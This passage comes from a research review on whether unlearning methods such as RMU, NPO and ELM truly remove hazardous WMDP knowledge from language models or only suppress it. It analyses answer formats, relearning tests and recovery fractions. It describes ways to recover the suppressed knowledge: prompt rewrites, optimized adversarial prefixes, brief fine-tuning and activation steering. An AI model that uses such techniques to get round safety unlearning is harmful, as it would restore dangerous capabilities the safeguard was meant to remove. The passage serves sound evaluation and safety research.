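| RMU | 27.13 | 56.00 | 47.12 | 39.80 |
| One SAE feature at strength −200 | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SSPU | 23.91 | 55.55 | 48.47 | 42.08 |

SSPU leads RMU by 3.2 points, which is the difference between a score at chance and one slightly above it. The row for a single SAE feature shows how badly steering without a gate can perform, but it poorly represents SAE methods in general, since DSG did better on the same model.

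RMU does far better here than in the DSG comparison, where the same model kept 88% accuracy on the filtered cybersecurity questions. After correcting for guessing, RMU left about 17% of the original above-chance accuracy here and 84% in the DSG comparison. The question sets differ, and RMU's MMLU loss here (about 1.5% of the original score) would have broken DSG's 99% rule. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a good part of DSG's lead on cybersecurity came from how Muhamed and colleagues tuned and selected RMU.

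Wang and colleagues also rewrote the cybersecurity questions in four styles, such as a hypothetical scenario or a short story. Steering a single feature did not withstand the rewrites. Accuracy was between 33% and 42%, so at least this form of SAE suppression can fail against users who only send prompts. With SSPU, accuracy stayed at or below 25% in all four styles, and RMU was 2.8 points worse than SSPU on average.

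The robustness experiments on SSPU use rewritten prompts, which test how well a model withholds its answers, and don't include further training on any data. SSPU is unlikely to have removed the hazardous knowledge, because it resembles RMU. Both methods steer hazardous activations toward a random target, and SSPU changes weights only in layers 1 to 3 of a 26-layer model. Li and colleagues were able to reverse RMU by fine-tuning, and SSPU's objective has no term that would make its change harder to reverse.

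## Whether fine-tuned models lose the knowledge or only fail in the answer format

If RMU or NPO only damages a model's ability to pick the right letter, the knowledge should reappear when evaluators use another format, such as scoring the text of each option or letting the model write its own answer. If the knowledge is gone, the model should fail in every format. Several groups tested other formats in 2025, and their results don't fit either prediction neatly.

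### Two scores for the same question

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared two ways of working out which option a model $M$ prefers. Let $q$ be the question, let $a_1$ to $a_4$ be the wordings of the four options, and let $p$ be the full prompt, in which the lettered options follow the question. Letter scoring takes the most probable letter:

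$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p; M)$$

Text scoring takes the option whose wording has the highest average log probability per token:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q; M)$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the option. Without the division by $|a|$, short options would nearly always win, because every extra token lowers the total probability. Suppose a two-token option has a total probability of 0.04 and a four-token option has 0.01. Their averages are $-1.61$ and $-1.15$, so the longer option wins.

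With text scoring, the model no longer has to answer with letters, but it also can't compare the options or rule any out, because the prompt contains only $q$. A low text score may therefore mean that the task is harder, so the fair comparison is with the original model's text score, not its letter score.

### Recovery in one format but not the other

Feng and colleagues tested relearning in models treated with RMU and NPO, using data from the retain set. The models regained roughly the original model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when scored by answer letter, but they recovered less when scored by answer text, most clearly with NPO.

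The extra training may have mostly retaught the models how to answer multiple-choice questions. A model that had recovered the facts should also assign a higher probability to the correct wording, and the NPO-treated model apparently didn't. But in one of these experiments, Feng and colleagues had applied NPO to biology material in multiple-choice form, whereas RMU used research papers. NPO's penalty on the wording of the answers could easily survive a little training on other material. The suppression would then explain the low text score, and the facts could still be in the weights.

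Models usually needed fewer examples to relearn when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data, even if the other format carried the same information. An evaluator who chooses the wrong format could conclude that an unlearning method is much more robust than it is.

The gap between formats is widest in a test that placed an optimized prefix, a string of tokens tuned by automated search to bring back lost answers, before each biology question. With the prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it answered by letter, but 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked its open-ended answers. The second score is hard to interpret because they describe the measure both as open-ended generation and as a text task. If the model was choosing among four written answers, guessing would score 25%, so 26.3% would show no recovery, but if it was writing freely, guessing would score close to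 zero and 26.3% would be well above chance. Feng and colleagues see little improvement in this score, and they suspect that part of the rise in the letter score comes from new information in the prefix.

Another of their experiments used the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject. For each question, a search looked for a short added string that would make Zephyr-7B give the correct answer, and the attempt succeeded if the string stayed under a fixed length. Feng and colleagues ran this with three definitions of giving the correct answer:

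| Task | What the model has to do | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Rank the correct letter above the other three | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| Option | Rank the correct letter above every other token | Far fewer successes | Far fewer successes |
| Generate | Write out the correct answer | Fewer successes | More successes than the original model |

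On the first task alone, neither method appears to do much. On the second, both appear effective, with RMU slightly ahead. On the third, NPO appears worse than no unlearning.

The difference between the first two tasks looks like a failure of format. After unlearning, a short string can still make the correct letter more likely than the other letters, but not more likely than everything else the model might write. This is weak evidence of knowledge, though, because a suitable string might steer the model to a wrong letter just as easily.

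The result for NPO on the writing task also depends on the measure used. For each question, Feng and colleagues divided the length of the correct answer by the length of the shortest string that produced it, so a higher ratio means the answer is easier to extract. On biology, the median ratio fell from 2.50 in the original model to 1.58 after NPO and to 1.25 after RMU. By this measure, NPO made the answers harder to extract, even though the success rate rose. With only 100 questions per subject, the success rates are uncertain by up to about 10 points either way.

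These experiments raise problems for both sides. Critics say that letter scoring exaggerates forgetting, but much of their evidence that the facts survive is a rise in the letter score after some intervention. The format can exaggerate that rise too.

### Questions that a model can guess

A model's multiple-choice score can rise without its hazardous knowledge returning, because many WMDP questions contain clues to their own answers. Farrell and colleagues noticed this in 2024, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured it more thoroughly. It found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Three large open models that were given the options without the questions scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the rate of random guessing.

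An unlearned model reached 53.9% with an optimized prefix, which is within that range. In principle, the prefix could have raised the score by making the model better at using clues in the options, without any knowledge of biology. That is less likely for a small model, and it would be a poor explanation for a return to the original Zephyr-7B's score of about 64%. Partial recovery in choosing the right letter is therefore much weaker evidence that the model kept the knowledge than full recovery would be.

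O'Brien and colleagues provide more direct evidence that multiple-choice scores can rise even when a model has little hazardous knowledge to recover. They trained models on data filtered to remove most hazardous texts, then searched for changes to the models' activations that would bring out correct answers. The changes worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to answer without the options. Because the models had never seen most of the hazardous texts, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the search had found general tricks for multiple choice. In a separate experiment, they trained models on biology texts deliberately filled with errors, which often raised the hazard scores of filtered models. False texts shouldn't teach true facts, so they again suspect that the models had become better at exploiting the questions.

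To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 biology questions that all three large models had answered correctly from the options alone. This left 868 questions, which they call the robust set. They also made a fill-in version of the benchmark, which shows the model only the question and uses text scoring. For this they dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "All of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076. Ordinary models, with no unlearning, do much worse on both versions (accuracies in percent):

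| Model | All 1,273 questions | Robust set | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |

The two formats rank even untampered models differently. Gemma leads the unfiltered model by eight points on the full test but ties with it on the fill-in version, where Tulu also overtakes Llama. The fill-in version also leaves little room to measure the effect of unlearning, because the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance. Neither removing all the knowledge nor fully recovering it could change the score by more than that. Some of the difference that Feng and colleagues found between letter and text scoring may come from this lower ceiling.

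Choosing the right answer without seeing the question doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, however. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes the use of shallow cues from cases in which the model infers the question from the options. Given only the options swallow, ostrich, heron and gull, a model might guess that the question is about flight and choose the ostrich. That inference requires some knowledge of birds. *BenchMarker* therefore has models guess the missing question, and reports a shortcut only if they choose the right answer and their guess doesn't match the real question.

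O'Brien and colleagues made no such check, and their own results suggest that the 405 removed questions do test knowledge. On these questions the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, while their most strictly filtered model scored 49.1%. On the robust set the two scored 43.2% and 34.7%. After subtracting 25 points for guessing, filtering removed about half of the accuracy in each group:

$$\frac{49.1-25}{73.3-25}\approx 0.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{34.7-25}{43.2-25}\approx 0.53$$

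If the removed questions had depended on clues alone, filtering should have barely changed accuracy on them. They seem to be easier questions that test some real biology but also contain clues, so discarding them makes the test less able to detect knowledge.

The cybersecurity questions have similar weaknesses. For example, a hypothetical question about what a program's "maximum width" setting does would contain most of its own answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at which questions a Llama model began to answer correctly again when its unlearning was attacked. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, and in 1 of the 7 where it did not. This is consistent with some of the apparent recovery being guessing, but with 28 questions the difference could easily be chance.

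### A case where the format changes the ranking

The fill-in version also allowed a small test of the critics' main claim. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered models with an unfiltered model that they had fine-tuned with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the weights so that activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. If the benchmark favors suppression, circuit breaking should look better than filtering on multiple choice, but filtering should look better on the fill-in version, which has no letters or options.

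Circuit breaking, which suppresses answers, did slightly better on the robust multiple-choice questions than the filtered models, which had never learned most of the material. The filtered models did slightly better on the fill-in version, where they scored at about chance. O'Brien and colleagues describe the two approaches as comparable overall, but their ranking depended on the question format.

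O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered model differed from the unfiltered one only because it had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained both models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents that excluded the hazardous subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust set, so practice did not explain the difference between them.

This result helps in reading the relearning tests. Their filtered models scored 40 to 41% on the full biology test, so a model without the knowledge can reach about 40% if it can use the format normally. Practice with the format might therefore lift an unlearned model from 30% to about 40%, even if the facts were gone. Fine-tuning that takes the model well beyond that has probably brought back old knowledge or taught it something new. (The 40% comes from one family of models, and a stronger one might exploit the clues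 better.)

### An "I don't know" option

An option to decline might distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that avoids giving it. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original Zephyr-7B chose it 12.4% of the time, the model treated with RMU 62.5%, and the model treated with NPO 94.2%.

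These figures fit real ignorance and trained avoidance equally well. A model that has lost the facts should say so if it can, and on that reading NPO removed the most knowledge. The case for avoidance rests on the scoring. Reisizadeh and colleagues ranked the five options by the probability of their wording, not of their letters. NPO's penalty on hazardous answers probably also makes other technical phrases about the same subject less likely. An ordinary English sentence that the training didn't affect can then rank first regardless of its meaning.

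Gu and colleagues found that their NPO-treated model chose option E about as often when it was a sentence about the weather as when it was "I don't know". They ranked the answer letters, so a habit of answering E explains their result. That habit should matter less when options are scored by their text, so repeating the control that way would show whether the meaning of the fifth option makes any difference. Testing a model trained on filtered data would also help, because nobody has reported how often a model that never had the knowledge chooses the fifth option.

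Zephyr-7B's results before unlearning give another reason for doubt. After a correction for guessing, it seems to lack the knowledge to answer nearly half of the four-option questions, yet it chose the fifth option, which indicates not knowing, on only 12.4%. If that option understates an ordinary model's ignorance this much, a high rate of choosing it after unlearning can't directly measure ignorance either.

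Reisizadeh and colleagues then removed the answer options, had the models write their own answers, and used another language model to judge these against the correct option. NPO produced gibberish or strings of placeholder symbols, and the judge found no leaked knowledge. The researchers interpret this in one place as forgetting so aggressive that it damages the model's writing, and in another as proof that NPO "effectively removes target knowledge". Only the first interpretation is justified, because gibberish isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

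RMU behaved differently. At low randomness, its written answers leaked almost nothing. At high randomness, some of them supported the correct option, and the measured leak grew with the number of answers sampled per question. Taken at face value, these results show knowledge appearing in a second answer format.

But the measure uses only the most revealing of many answers, and a model without the knowledge will sometimes be right if it gets enough attempts. In the same paper's tests on TOFU's invented authors, a model that had never seen the texts to be forgotten "leaked" in 16.9% of cases with one answer per question and in 62.2% with 128. The problem is worse when the answers are letters, because a model that picks at random from four will be right at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. For WMDP, the tests include no model that never learned the material, so it is unclear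 how much of RMU's leak is due to chance.

### Well-formed and malformed answers

The most direct test of the format explanation is to check what a model writes when it should give a letter. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 models. They counted an answer as well-formed only if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D. They counted any other output, such as an explanation, a refusal or gibberish, as malformed and gave it 25%, the expected score for a guess. Separately, they applied letter scoring to every question, whatever the model had written.

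Only about 40% of the answers from the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B were well-formed, and about 40% of those were correct. Its overall accuracy by written answer was therefore about

$$0.40 \times 40\% + 0.60 \times 25\% = 31\%$$

The original model scored 66.5%. Most of the RMU model's answers were not in the required format, but accuracy on the rest was well above chance. At first sight, these results support the critics.

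However, accuracy by written letter and accuracy by letter scoring agreed closely. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't hiding knowledge by refusing or by breaking the format. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, since the two measures must match wherever the model writes a letter. Any difference has to come from the malformed answers. Suppose letter scoring gives the RMU-treated model about 30% overall, as other groups have found, and let $x$ be its accuracy on the questions where it wrote something malformed. Then

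$$0.40 \times 40\% + 0.60\,x \approx 30\%, \qquad x \approx 23\%$$

which is about chance. Behind the gibberish, in other words, the four letters were in no useful order. If RMU had spoiled only the output format, $x$ should have stayed close to the original model's accuracy.

The well-formed answers point the same way. On those questions the format was fine, and accuracy was still about 40% instead of 66.5%. (The questions that still got a letter may not be typical. They could be harder than average, or they could be the ones that set off RMU's disruption least.)

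Jang and colleagues write that the accuracy of the well-formed answers supports the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses outputs, but they also credit RMU with robustly removing knowledge. Neither conclusion follows from these tests. Linear probes again found nothing useful in the RMU-treated model's activations, but a disruption early in the model's processing would explain that result, along with the unordered letters and the gibberish.

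Another of the eight methods, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), also had an accuracy of about 30%, but about 90% of its answers were well-formed, so formatting errors could hardly explain its low score. The two models had failed in quite different ways despite having nearly the same hazard score. Rewording the questions or padding them with unrelated text made little difference to most methods, but in the worst case it brought ELM's accuracy back up to 57.3%.

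### RMU, NPO and ELM separately

RMU impairs more than the answer format. The model has trouble producing a letter, but it also ranks the letters badly when it doesn't have to write one, and it does worse even when its answers are well-formed. Suppression is still plausible, because relearning restores letter accuracy to about its original level, and clues in the options probably don't explain all of that recovery. RMU seems to block the use of the knowledge before the model chooses a format. Easley and Farquhar's comparison on Gemma 2 9B suggests that RMU may also have a weaker effect on written answers than on letters.

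Among the fine-tuning methods, NPO is the one for which changing the answer format is least informative. The model's text scores stay low after relearning, it nearly always chooses "I don't know", and its free answers are unreadable, so the failure is certainly not limited to choosing answer letters. Removing the knowledge might produce all of these results, but so might only making the wording of hazardous answers improbable, which is what NPO trains the model to do. The higher success rate when a search tried to make the model write correct answers is somewhat against removal, but it is based on 100 questions and conflicts with the ratio from the same experiment.

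ELM, the simplest case, scores near chance, but changing the prompt restores most of the lost accuracy without any training. Checking only for malformed answers would not reveal this suppression, because ELM keeps the answer format almost intact.

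## How much knowledge can be recovered after unlearning

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune an unlearned model and then measure its accuracy again. If the fine-tuning texts lack the hazardous facts but the model still regains hundreds of correct answers, most of those answers probably remained in the weights after unlearning.

Results from different models are easier to compare as a recovery fraction, the share of the lost accuracy that the test brings back:

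$$R = \frac{a_{\text{relearned}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy on the hazardous questions at each stage. If unlearning lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 30% and relearning raises it to 54%, the recovery fraction is 24/30, or 0.8. A high fraction after very little training suggests suppression, but a low fraction is harder to interpret because a model damaged by unlearning may also fail to recover.

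### Ten texts and four hundred answers

The best-known early result comes from Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned their three treated versions of Zephyr-7B on samples of different kinds and sizes. They used between 5 and 1,000 samples from the forget set, from a retain set of general biology, or from Wikipedia. With only ten samples from the retain set, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions changed as follows (the original model scored 64.4%):

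| Treatment | After treatment, % | After ten retain-set samples, % | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 0.92 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 0.66 |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 0.80 |

The model's MMLU score fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three versions recovered fully.

RMU's gain of 31.7 points means the model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten texts on general biology can't contain 400 answers about dangerous pathogens, even if a few touch on the subject, so the model must already have had most of those answers.

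NPO resisted knowledge recovery better than the other two methods, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as "signs of deep unlearning". They suggest that gradient ascent, from which NPO derives, may be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights. But their NPO model also lost six points on MMLU, and some of its resistance could come from this general loss of ability.

Recovery doesn't always require training. Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU-treated model back to 64.7% by changing its activations while it ran, but similar changes brought the NPO-treated model only to 45.1%.

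One figure from this work has entered the later literature with the wrong label. Feng and colleagues write that RMU's accuracy rose to 62.4% after relearning on five samples from the retain set, but those five samples came from the forget set. The corresponding figures were 47.4% for NPO and 57.3% for the refusal-trained model. The mistake makes little difference to the size of RMU's recovery, since ten retain-set samples did almost as well. It does matter for the argument, because forget-set texts can contain answers and retain-set texts are not supposed to. (Five abstracts of research papers couldn't contain 400 answers either.)

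### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

General and hazardous biology overlap, so a model could work out some of the answers from background in the retain-set text. Deeb and Roger tried to rule this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that are independent of one another.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer can't be guessed, such as whether an invented bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the bridge opened in the other year. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. Then removal requires

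$$I\left(U(\theta);\,Y\right) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model. A high accuracy on such questions shows that the information is there, however, and Deeb and Roger designed a test that gives a suppressed model a good chance to reach one.

One test is to unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the opening years of many bridges, then split the set at random, retrain the model on one part, and test it on the other. If unlearning removed the facts, the model can relearn the first part but will still have to guess on the second, because one bridge's opening year can't be inferred from another's. If the knowledge was only suppressed, retraining may lead the model to give opening years again, including those it hasn't been retaught.

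Some questions in the published version of WMDP rely on the same piece of information and others test a skill, so Deeb and Roger made a version with less overlap for this test. They also used a set of twentieth-century events and their years, and questions from MMLU, which they sorted into categories with little in common. Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts. They retrained the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth, then repeated the test with a different choice of groups and averaged the results.

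Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on wrong answers. They looked mainly at unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material, so general damage is unlikely to explain the results. They report that after retraining, all three kinds of model recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts the retraining had not covered.

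This 88% is not a recovery fraction as defined above. It is a ratio of two accuracies, that of the unlearned model after retraining and that of the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{a_{\text{unlearned, retrained}}}{a_{\text{original, retrained}}}$$

On a four-option test, the recovery rate is higher than the recovery fraction because even a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate of 42%. If an unlearned model went from 30% to 52.8%, its recovery rate would be 88% but its recovery fraction would be 0.76, which still means it regained most of the accuracy lost in unlearning.

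The ratio also has the advantage of partly correcting for practice with multiple-choice questions. Both models get the same practice, so any benefit to the original counts against the unlearned model. The correction is incomplete because the original could already handle the format and had less to gain. Each average is based on 314 test answers, so the accuracies are uncertain by roughly five points either way.

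Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on facts that the model had not learned in its original training. They invented names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning. The results suggest that facts taught this way are harder to recover than facts from the original training. If that holds generally, benchmarks such as TOFU, which are built on invented facts, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on hazardous knowledge.

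### Eleven methods and fifty documents

The widest comparison so far is more recent. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to four models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They put 11 of the methods through a relearning test in which each model trained on 50 forget-set documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies after unlearning and after relearning were as follows, in percent:

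| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 25.9 → 44.1 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 → 68.7 | 25.6 → 44.2 | 61.4 → 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4 | 27.6 → 42.9 | 62.9 → 64.7 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 → 69.7 | 27.3 → 42.5 | 60.8 → 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.6 → 26.6 | 26.8 → 28.7 |
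| Gradient difference | 24.7 → 27.2 | 26.6 → 24.4 | 24.0 → 25.7 |

Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO. Averaged over the two hazardous subjects, accuracy recovered by 27 points for RMU and 30 for Adaptive-RMU, but by about 1 point or less for the methods that had severely damaged the model. RMU's accuracy on general subjects barely changed, so an overall improvement in the model can't explain its recovery on the hazardous ones.

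NPO regained only 16 points, which might suggest that it had removed more than RMU. In fact it had lost only 17 points in the first place, so nearly everything came back there too. The recovery fractions, calculated from the accuracies that Ataee and Triantafillou report and averaged over both hazardous subjects, make this easier to see:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
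| RMU | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 0.98 | 0.97 | Lost too little to measure |
| NPO | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| SimNPO | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | About 0 | 0.01 |

Recovery was almost complete after RMU on all three models. It was lower after NPO, especially on Zephyr-7B, where 0.72 is close to the 0.66 implied by Łucki and colleagues' ten-sample test. The two groups used different data and trained their NPO models separately, so the agreement is some evidence that NPO is harder to reverse on Zephyr-7B. This evidence doesn't extend to the Llama models.

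The models might have learned some of the answers from the relearning data, which here came from the forget set. But for RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the two gains together amount to more than 800 questions, so each of the 50 documents would have had to supply about 16 answers on average, which is implausible for ordinary research papers and web pages.

The experiment also includes a control that resolves most of the doubt. Three of the methods had barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's hazard scores, and the resulting models went through the same relearning. They had plenty of room to improve, since they were still getting about 30% of the biology questions and 56% of the cybersecurity questions wrong, but their average accuracy changed by only −0.2 to +0.6 points. If fifty documents add so little to a nearly unchanged model, they can't have taught the RMU-treated model more than a small part of its 27 points.

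The largest model, Qwen3-32B, adds little to the comparison because most methods failed to make it unlearn anything. RMU left its biology accuracy at 83.0%, slightly above the original's 81.5%. The RMU model's gain of only 0.1 points in the relearning test is therefore not evidence that it resists relearning.

### When nothing comes back

On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent has a recovery fraction of zero, the same as a model with the knowledge removed would have. But the unlearned model scored 26.8% on general subjects, barely above chance, where the original had scored 65.7%. It could no longer answer questions about history or law, and the fifty documents didn't restore that ability. The test can't show whether its weights still contain facts about viruses, because the model can't express facts about anything.

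A model that looks ruined after unlearning can still recover much of what it lost, as one version of Zephyr-7B did. Gradient ascent and gradient difference each left Zephyr-7B at about chance on the hazardous questions and at 26% on general subjects, compared with 60% for the original. After the same relearning, the model treated with gradient ascent regained 16.5 points on the hazardous questions, more than half of its loss, while the one treated with gradient difference regained only 0.3 points.

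This doesn't show that gradient difference removed the knowledge, because a little more training, or training on different texts, might have repaired that model too. Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one amount of relearning and expect that a stronger test would recover more from every model. They attribute the wrecked models' low recovery to collapse.

A third way to get a low recovery fraction is to make a model hard to train, which some methods aim to do. The knowledge may still be in place. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning speed is a poor measure of removal for such methods, and Łucki and colleagues mention one, TAR, that prevents some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. Slow relearning under one procedure is therefore weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because another procedure may be much faster.

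A relearning test gives stronger evidence that knowledge remains than that it was removed. If accuracy returns after training on texts without the answers, the knowledge was still in the model. If accuracy doesn't return, the knowledge may be gone, but the model may also be broken, or the test may have been too weak or of the wrong kind.

### Looking for removal in the weights

A test that examined the weights directly would avoid this asymmetry. Ataee and Triantafillou developed a measure called Concept Fisher, or CoFi, which estimates how sensitive a model's loss on a set of texts is to each of its weights. (The loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text.) For a set of texts $\mathcal{C}$ and a weight $\theta_i$, they compute the average squared gradient

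$$s_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{C}}\left[g_i(x;\theta)^2\right]$$

where $g_i(x;\theta)$ is the rate at which the loss on text $x$ changes with that weight. They collect these values into a long vector $\mathbf{s}$ and measure how much it changes between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(\mathcal{C}) = 100\% \times \frac{\left\|\mathbf{s}(\theta) - \mathbf{s}(\theta')\right\|}{\left\|\mathbf{s}(\theta)\right\|}$$

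On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted the measure by 7.05% on hazardous texts, 6.04% on harmless texts from the same field, and 0.24% on Wikipedia. Gradient ascent shifted it by 4.17%, 6.86% and 15.26%, respectively. The large shift on Wikipedia shows, without a relearning test, that gradient ascent badly damaged the model, although a general MMLU score would have shown this too.

Across the 11 models in the relearning test, those with a larger shift on hazardous texts tended to gain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). In the eight models that unlearning had not wrecked, nearly all the lost accuracy came back, so the gain nearly equaled the loss. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than the fact that methods which change the model more also lower its hazard score more. If so, it does not show that the shift predicts how much knowledge unlearning had merely hidden.

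Ataee and Triantafillou state that a shift could reflect removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses its knowledge. For example, RMU had a substantial shift on hazardous texts but a recovery fraction of 0.99. For now, these measurements can show where unlearning changed a model, but they can't replace an attempt to recover the knowledge.

### Does relearning only restore the format?

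Critics of relearning tests have offered other explanations for the recovered accuracy, and one is renewed practice with multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues give a rough limit on this effect, since they reached about 40% on the full biology test without most of the hazardous knowledge. Counting only the accuracy above that level, the recovery fractions from the ten-sample test become

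$$\frac{61.6-40}{64.4-40}\approx 0.89 \qquad \frac{52.7-40}{64.4-40}\approx 0.52 \qquad \frac{57.0-40}{64.4-40}\approx 0.70$$

for RMU, NPO and refusal training. RMU's recovery survives almost intact, while NPO's looks much less complete.

The data used for retraining support the same distinction. Łucki and colleagues retrained the RMU-treated model on ordinary biology texts, which gave it no practice in choosing letters. They retrained the NPO and refusal-trained models on multiple-choice questions written from such texts, because the original unlearning had used that format. Those two models' scores may therefore have recovered partly because the models regained the ability to answer in that format. This would also fit the finding that NPO's scores recover less when evaluators compare the wording of the options.

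With 1,000 retain-set samples, however, even NPO returned to the original model's score of about 64%. That is far above what the filtered models reached, and practice with the format probably couldn't produce it if the facts had been removed.

### Related data and invented authors

Feng and colleagues also object that the texts used for relearning may be unintentionally related to the test questions. They demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that came out before TOFU and so could not have learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly.

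There was no hidden knowledge to recover in this experiment, but in a relearning test the same rise in score would have looked like a failure of unlearning. The experiment is good evidence that a rising score alone doesn't show that knowledge survived unlearning, and that a relearning test needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

It's less clear why the score rose. Feng and colleagues conclude that the data contain spurious correlations, and that training on one part may introduce knowledge about the rest. They treat the questions as if each were about a different person, but there are ten questions per author. If the 500 training questions were drawn at random, more than nine in ten of the remaining questions would be about an author who also appeared in training. Training on a question about an author's birthplace could easily help the model answer one about the language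 the author writes in. If the researchers instead kept each author's questions together when splitting the data, the model may have learned which invented answers tend to be correct, or how to answer by letter.

All of these explanations could also apply to WMDP, though the effects would have to be large to matter. Phi-1.5 trained on at least 100 questions in the same format as the test. But the RMU model recovered after training on ten biology texts in a different format, and the nearly untouched Llama models gained almost nothing from fifty hazardous documents. Unintended relationships between the two sets would have raised the Llama models' scores too. This objection also applies much less to Deeb and Roger's independent facts, especially the years of historical events.

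### Can a test supply the answers itself?

The most quantitative version of the objection concerns the optimized prefix that raised an unlearned model's letter score to 53.9%. Łucki and colleagues had found this string of 100 tokens for the RMU-treated model, and Feng and colleagues calculated whether it could simply contain the answers. Choosing one of four letters takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and the model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so their two estimates are

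$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits needed}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits available}$$

By this count, the string is just large enough to contain the knowledge, so they conclude that they can't tell from the result whether the string reactivated old knowledge or added new knowledge.

Their estimate of what is needed is actually too high. A code that may be wrong on nearly half of the questions can be much shorter than one that lists 55% of the answers exactly. For $n$ four-option questions and an accuracy $a$, information theory gives a minimum of

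$$B = n\left[\log_2 4 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3\right], \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

if the correct letters are evenly spread and independent. With $n = 1273$ and $a = 0.539$, this comes to about 350 bits. In principle, then, the string could hold the answers four times over.

The string has room for the answers, but they would have to get into it during the search, which Łucki and colleagues ran on only six questions. The correct letters for six questions amount to 12 bits. The search also compared the unlearned model with the original, which can answer many of the questions correctly, but as they describe it, the comparison used the same six questions. Nothing in the procedure would have passed on the answers to the other 1,267. Even if the string did contain a compressed answer key, a language model would have to decode it from odd tokens and match each question to its place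 in the key, and no one has shown that a model can do this.

Feng and colleagues support their estimate with a second experiment. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it had memorized the biology test questions, then used this copy and seven of the questions to search for a string. Adding the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the string carried knowledge from the copy to the original.

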